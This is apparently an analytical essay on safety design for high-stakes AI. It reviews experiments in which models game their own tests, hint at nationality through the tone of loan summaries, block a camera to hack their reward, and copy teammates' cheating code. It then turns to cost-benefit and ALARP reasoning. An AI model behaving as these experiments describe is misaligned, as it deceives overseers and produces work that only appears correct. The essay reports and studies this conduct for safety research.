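- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Under step approval, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.
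- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Under step approval, nationality did not affect the decisions.
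- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Under step approval, it pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

The lost reward is easiest to measure in the loan experiment. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 - 0.3), while one that used it could average 1.0. In the grid world, the agent scored one box instead of two. The designers did not want the agents to earn the extra reward in either experiment, so these losses do not show how much useful work the method would give up elsewhere.

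The size of that drawback depends on what the overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent that needed their approval for every move would probably not have learned it. With perfect approval, the method would in theory find the best possible strategy, but no real overseer has perfect foresight.

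In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested a less perfect overseer in the grid world. In the data released from the original experiment, the agent hacked its reward 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training. Under step approval, it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed to do the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might make it more capable but might also bring the hacking back.

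The method fails if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision was right. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Step approval also doesn't prevent some kinds of reward hacking. A model can cheat within one step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests, or it can mislead the overseer about what an action will do. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and none can be capable of causing unacceptable harm on its own. An agent could also follow a harmful plan it learned elsewhere, because step approval removes only the incentive that this training would otherwise create.

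Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for most current systems, since better monitoring is usually enough and reduces performance less. They make an exception where developers "cannot tolerate even low rates of disguised failures" and do not trust their monitors to catch every one. A system with a near-zero limit on catastrophic failures fits that description.

### Teams that overlook the whole

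Some scaffolds divide work among agents that each have tools and can take many actions. This is more flexible than making one model call per step, but the complete result may go unchecked.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each basic team, a manager divided the job among eight programmers, who could not message one another. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

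The agents had to choose between their two goals, saving money and saving lives. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients would bring the average cost across all 100 test cases to at least $1,445.

The teams' programs usually missed more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how safe a team will be from tests of one agent, or even of the same team on another task.

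The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but here it meant that a dangerous program could pass through nine agents without any of them taking responsibility for it.

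They then tried several changes to the basic team. These are the average differences across five models:

| Arrangement | Change in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points |
| Written safety requirements | +15.2 points |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 points |
| One programmer in charge of safety | +26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | +31.8 points |

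The most reliable remedy combined written requirements with a safety lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety.

The evidence that a safety lead can help is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted statistically for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but the researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so this does not prove that they caused the gap. The same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap in the news task, and that result could be due to chance. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

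### Teams that learn to cheat

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from work they are supposed to check or build on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task honestly.

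Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' programs, which automatic checks had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted program that cheated, 94 percent went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest programs. Even before any teammate had submitted a program, 33 percent cheated if their instructions mentioned that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

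In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but did not fully solve the problem, because the rejected programs stayed in the shared file and still showed agents a way to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 (34 percent) cheated. Reading agents' written reasoning is also becoming a weaker safeguard, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

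Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated when they were warned about a cheat before the system had marked it as accepted, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came afterward.

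The results are limited because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. So cheating does not always spread, but a test of one agent working alone could miss the spread completely.

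Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected work from the shared file would stop the spread. In the million-step scaffold, calls already cannot see one another's votes, and the software discards rejected responses, so one bad answer cannot lead the next call to repeat it. A team of agents could work under similar restrictions, but then the agents could not build on one another's work, which is a large part of what makes a team useful.

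## When the requirement justifies a different design

Keeping agents from seeing one another's work makes a team safer but less useful, and every other alternative to a general agent involves a similar trade. Let p_G be the chance per year that a general agent causes a catastrophe, and p_R the chance with a restricted design. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the capability cost, meaning the value of the work given up each year. The restricted design is worth choosing if

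(p_G - p_R) × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the restricted design cuts its probability from one in 10,000 a year to one in 10 million. The restricted design saves about $10 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth choosing if the work lost to the restrictions is worth less than that. A further hundredfold improvement, to one in a billion, would be worth less than $10,000 a year. Extreme reliability is therefore worth its cost only when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the same improvement would be worth nearly $10 million a year.

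### Deciding without a measured probability

The condition is hard to apply because nobody knows p_G. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. If the company in the example above knows only that its agent's annual risk is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, a perfectly safe replacement could be worth anything from $10 million to $1,000 a year.

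Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks at work, explains in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* how it handles such decisions. It uses the same kind of upper and lower limits as for nuclear plants, and operators must make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a test that British courts set out in 1949. In terms of the condition above, the operator may refuse the restricted design only if

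C > d × (p_G - p_R) × L

where d is the permitted disproportion. HSE has no formula for d, but its nuclear inspectors have started from 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. With a factor of 10, the company in the example would have to give up as much as $100 million of work a year to save $10 million in expected losses. As *ALARP—What does it really mean?* points out, conventional cost-benefit analysis would stop at $10 million.

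This approach favours safety in doubtful cases, but it still requires an estimate of the risk, and a factor of 10 is small when that estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP also eases the problem of existential catastrophes, whose severity seems infinite. This seems doubtful, because if L is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate, and the operator would have to adopt every possible measure, including not building the system.

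HSE also accepts that society may reject a hazard because its consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". When nobody can estimate the likelihood, HSE works from credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and demands stricter measures if the harm would be irreversible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar precautionary argument about advanced AI. HSE acknowledges that basing decisions on worst cases can lead to overestimated risks and to costs out of proportion to the benefits.

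A fixed limit avoids putting a price on a catastrophe, but somebody has to choose the limit. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is one in 5,000 per year. It comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from a group of plants just tolerable after improvements. Nobody has explicitly made an equivalent judgment for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should make it through a democratic process, and that developers currently make it implicitly when they choose their safeguards.

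In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the open-ended requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping its dose limits (NRC, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the principle had protected Americans for 50 years. Whatever the merits of that change, inspectors can still enforce a dose limit because they can measure a radiation dose, but they have no instrument that measures the chance that an agent will cause a catastrophe. A limit on that chance therefore has to become a requirement they can check, such as one for a lock the agent cannot open.

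### Questions that can decide a case

People can often answer questions about a job even if they cannot calculate its risk. Five of them matter most for the choice of design:

1. **Is the worst failure irreversible?** If people can survive it, repair the damage and improve the next version, a general agent with ordinary safeguards may be good enough.
2. **Is there a safe state, and time to reach it?** If so, a simple protective system may remove most of the danger without replacing the agent. The three nuclear regulators similarly separate AI whose output somebody can verify before acting on it, such as a maintenance plan, from AI that must be right immediately.
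3. **Can people specify the forbidden outcome?** If they can, ordinary software may be able to block it, and engineers may be able to prove that it does.
4. **Can anyone show that the system meets the required failure rate?** If nobody can show this for either design, changing designs may only exchange one unknown risk for another.
5. **Can a restricted design do the job?** If it cannot, the choice is between accepting the agent's risk and leaving the work to people.

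The reliability requirement should decide the design when a failure would be irreversible, nobody can show that the general agent is reliable enough, and a restricted design can do the job with much better evidence of safety. If no design has adequate evidence, the case for using AI at all is weak. The three regulators accept that the consequences of failure in some nuclear uses may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

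### Switching equipment on a power grid

Grid control room staff open and close switches to route electricity, isolate faults and make lines safe for repair crews. A wrong command can electrocute a worker or start a blackout that spreads across a region, so some failures are irreversible.

Leaving the switches alone is usually safe, except just after a line fails, when the remaining lines may overload within minutes. The grid therefore needs automatic protection that can act even if the AI does nothing.

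Engineers can specify many of the forbidden outcomes, such as energising a line while a crew is working on it, or opening a switch when that would overload the remaining lines. Software can check for the first using a record of where crews are working, and for the second using a model of the network, which engineers already have.

Suppose the control room carries out 10,000 switching operations a year and will tolerate one fatal error in 1,000 years. The chance of a fatal error must then be at most 10^-7 per operation. By the rule of three, showing this for a general agent would take 30 million operations without a fatal error, or 3,000 years of normal work. The software that enforces the rule about repair crews is simple enough to prove correct, although the proof depends on accurate records and working sensors.

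A restricted design can also do most of the job. An AI model can forecast demand and propose a switching plan, and ordinary software can reject any command that breaks a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby would build protection around an untrusted model, an approach that best suits jobs with a definite purpose, like this one. The reliability requirement should therefore determine the design. The operator gives up some speed and a few unusual plans that the software cannot approve, but a general agent can still read weather reports, draft schedules and submit plans to the same checks.

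### Running a company's research programme

Suppose a drug company wants an AI system to run its research. The system would choose questions, design experiments, write software, order materials and decide what to try next. Most failures would waste money or produce a wrong result that somebody later corrects. A few would be irreversible, such as creating a dangerous virus or publishing instructions for making one. Pausing the programme is nearly always safe, though patients may wait longer for a treatment.

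The forbidden outcomes can be specified only in part. Software can restrict DNA orders to an approved list, but no precise rule identifies every dangerous discovery. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that harm in such open-ended work may come from what a system can do rather than from any failure. Nobody could show that the whole programme meets an extreme reliability level.

Restricted designs can do parts of this job. Narrow tools can propose molecules, and a non-agentic predictor might estimate which experiment would be most informative. Neither replaces an agent that can follow an unexpected result through weeks of varied work. The requirement therefore justifies taking certain powers away from the agent, such as ordering biological materials, controlling hazardous equipment and publishing results, but not replacing it everywhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists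 other ways to restrict an agent, including narrowing its knowledge and shortening its plans. The company could, for example, let the agent plan one experiment at a time and have a scientist approve each one.

The answer also depends on what the company studies. At a company that develops paint, limits on a few of the agent's powers would probably be enough. At a company that works on viruses or more powerful AI, many ordinary research steps could contribute to an irreversible harm, and the knowledge itself may be dangerous, so the case for keeping a general agent out of the programme is much stronger.

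### What each design offers

The designs support different claims, and a designer has to match the claim to the hazard:

| Design | Claim | Supporting evidence | Remaining risk | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent with safeguards | It rarely attempts serious harm, and safeguards stop most attempts | Tests, monitoring and past incidents | Rare or hidden failures, and safeguards that fail for the same reason as the agent | Least |
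| Simple separate safety system | It reaches a safe state before a specified catastrophe | Simple design, proofs and tests of repeated demands | Hazards it cannot detect, and mistakes shared with the main system | Work stopped by false alarms |
| Narrow tool | It is reliable within stated conditions | A list of hazards, representative tests and some proofs | Changed conditions and misuse | Everything outside its task |
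| Non-agentic predictor | Hidden goals do not shape its answers | A theorem with untested premises | Honest mistakes, misuse and agents built on top of it | Skills learned by acting, and some speed |
| Proven software around a model | The model cannot cause specified effects | A machine-checked proof | Errors in the trusted base, and harmful actions that the rules allow | Useful actions that the rules block |
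| Scaffold with checked steps | It makes few mistakes on long tasks | One run of a million moves, and a formula for voting | Errors that all samples share, and bad plans | Work that nobody can divide or check |

None of these claims gives a failure rate for a whole job. The grid operator could combine a narrow forecasting tool, proven switching rules and separate automatic protection, because each covers hazards that the others miss. Adding a scaffold that combines forecasts by voting would do little to protect repair crews.

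### Moving most of the work is not enough

Even an excellent design reduces risk only for the work that moves to it. Suppose a general agent has a 10^-4 chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, and a restricted design has a 10^-7 chance. If 90 percent of tasks move to the restricted design, the average chance per task becomes

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-4 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-5

The restricted design is 1,000 times safer, but total risk has fallen only about tenfold, because the tasks left with the agent account for 99 percent of the remaining risk. A perfect design would have achieved almost the same reduction. If the agent's remaining workload then grew to ten times its size, total risk would return to its original level. Cutting total risk a hundredfold would require moving all but 0.9 percent of the tasks to the restricted design.

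This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally dangerous. When they aren't, which tasks move matters more than how many, and the easiest ones to move are probably the routine ones. Suppose a tenth of the tasks carry 90 percent of the risk. Moving all the others would reduce the total risk by only about 10 percent, while moving just the dangerous tenth would reduce it by almost 90 percent.

### The harm of forgoing benefits

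Restrictions can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose a medical agent saves 1,000 people a year but adds a one in 10 million annual chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that risk adds 800 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the number of lives saved. If the added chance were one in a million, there would be 8,000 expected deaths a year, eight times the number saved. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart. The comparison also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction much worse.

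Britain's nuclear industry is a warning about too much caution. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government complains that regulators aim to keep the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1 percent of the average dose from all sources. It says this leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and the government argues that delay leaves the country dependent on fossil fuels. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which prompted these reforms, found that operators and regulators concentrate on reducing each local risk and often neglect the effects on cost, delay and national priorities.

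AI regulators could make the same mistake by demanding extreme reliability from systems that cannot do much harm. The three nuclear regulators give an example where AI may reduce total risk. Workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed to a sealed box, and an AI system that took over the work might occasionally damage the box but would spare them radiation. However, nuclear engineers can judge whether their rules are excessive because they have decades of operating experience and can measure exposure. Highly capable agents have no such record. Delay is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe, although not for people who die waiting for a cure.

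### Competition and rules for everyone

A company deciding for itself will usually give too little weight to catastrophic losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and a restricted design would reduce its annual probability by one in 10,000. The reduction is worth $1 billion a year to the world. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, even if a court makes it pay everything it has, so the reduction is worth only $10 million a year to its owners. If the restrictions cost $50 million a year in lost sales, the company would reject a change whose benefit to the world is twenty times its cost.

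Competition makes this worse, because customers can move to a rival with fewer restrictions. How companies report risk may also hide the problem. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies measure the risk a model adds to a baseline, but choose different baselines. A company that compared its model with the riskiest one already on sale could report no added risk, and its rivals could then do the same.

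Rules that bind every company remove the advantage of choosing the riskier design. Requiring a particular protection for a particular hazard, such as an independent interlock on grid switches, is more practical than setting a maximum failure rate, because inspectors could not verify an extremely low rate. Bloomfield and Rushby take this approach when they propose requiring monitoring and separation in high-risk uses.

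A design rule can be wasteful where the hazard is small. HSE gives the example of requiring furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. Rules should therefore depend on what a system can affect, and regulators should accept another design that offers equally good evidence of safety. The rules also need wide coverage. If 10 percent of the dangerous work moves to a country without the rule, the total risk can fall at most tenfold, however strict the rule is elsewhere.

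### Spending most on the most consequential actions

Companies might resist such rules less if the expensive protections applied to very few actions. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 0.1 percent of actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the average cost per action is

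0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or about 10 percent more than before. The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a model that developers have vetted more heavily. Even a very expensive safety method could then survive competition.

The difficulty is finding the dangerous actions in advance. Suppose all the risk lies in that 0.1 percent of actions, and that special treatment makes them 1,000 times safer. If the software that sorts actions misses 1 percent of the dangerous ones, the total risk falls only about 90-fold. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary actions, about ten of them would receive the special treatment for every dangerous one, because ordinary actions are so much more common. The average cost would then rise by about 109 percent instead of 10 percent. An agent could also try to avoid the checks by making a dangerous action look ordinary.

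One commenter asked Gooen what "top" tasks meant, since companies already screen requests for dangerous uses. Gooen replied that those screens mainly refuse requests such as bomb-making instructions, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work where mistakes are costly, such as changes to a database for a nuclear weapons programme. The distinction is useful, but obvious examples do not show that people can recognise nearly all the critical tasks.

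A nuclear example shows how easily people could miss such a case. The three regulators describe an AI system that studies a power station's turbine records and recommends skipping some maintenance. The job looks low-risk because the turbine is not part of the reactor's safety system. But less maintenance could make the turbine stop unexpectedly more often, and each stop could force the reactor to shut down. If emergency shutdowns became ten times as common, failures to shut down would too, even though nobody had changed the safety system.

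Gooen's other suggestion, to arrange the work so that only a few actions can do great harm, is more promising. Companies already do this when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests. The grid operator can do the same by sending every switching command through one proven program, so nobody has to guess which of the agent's other actions are dangerous. The drug company can put similar controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment.

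Gooen accepts that the plan would fail if risk were spread too widely across tasks, but does not expect that to happen given reasonable effort. This seems right for physical equipment and payments, where engineers can control the points at which harm occurs, but more doubtful for research and advice. A scientist may act on something in an agent's routine summary months later, when controls on the agent's actions can no longer help.
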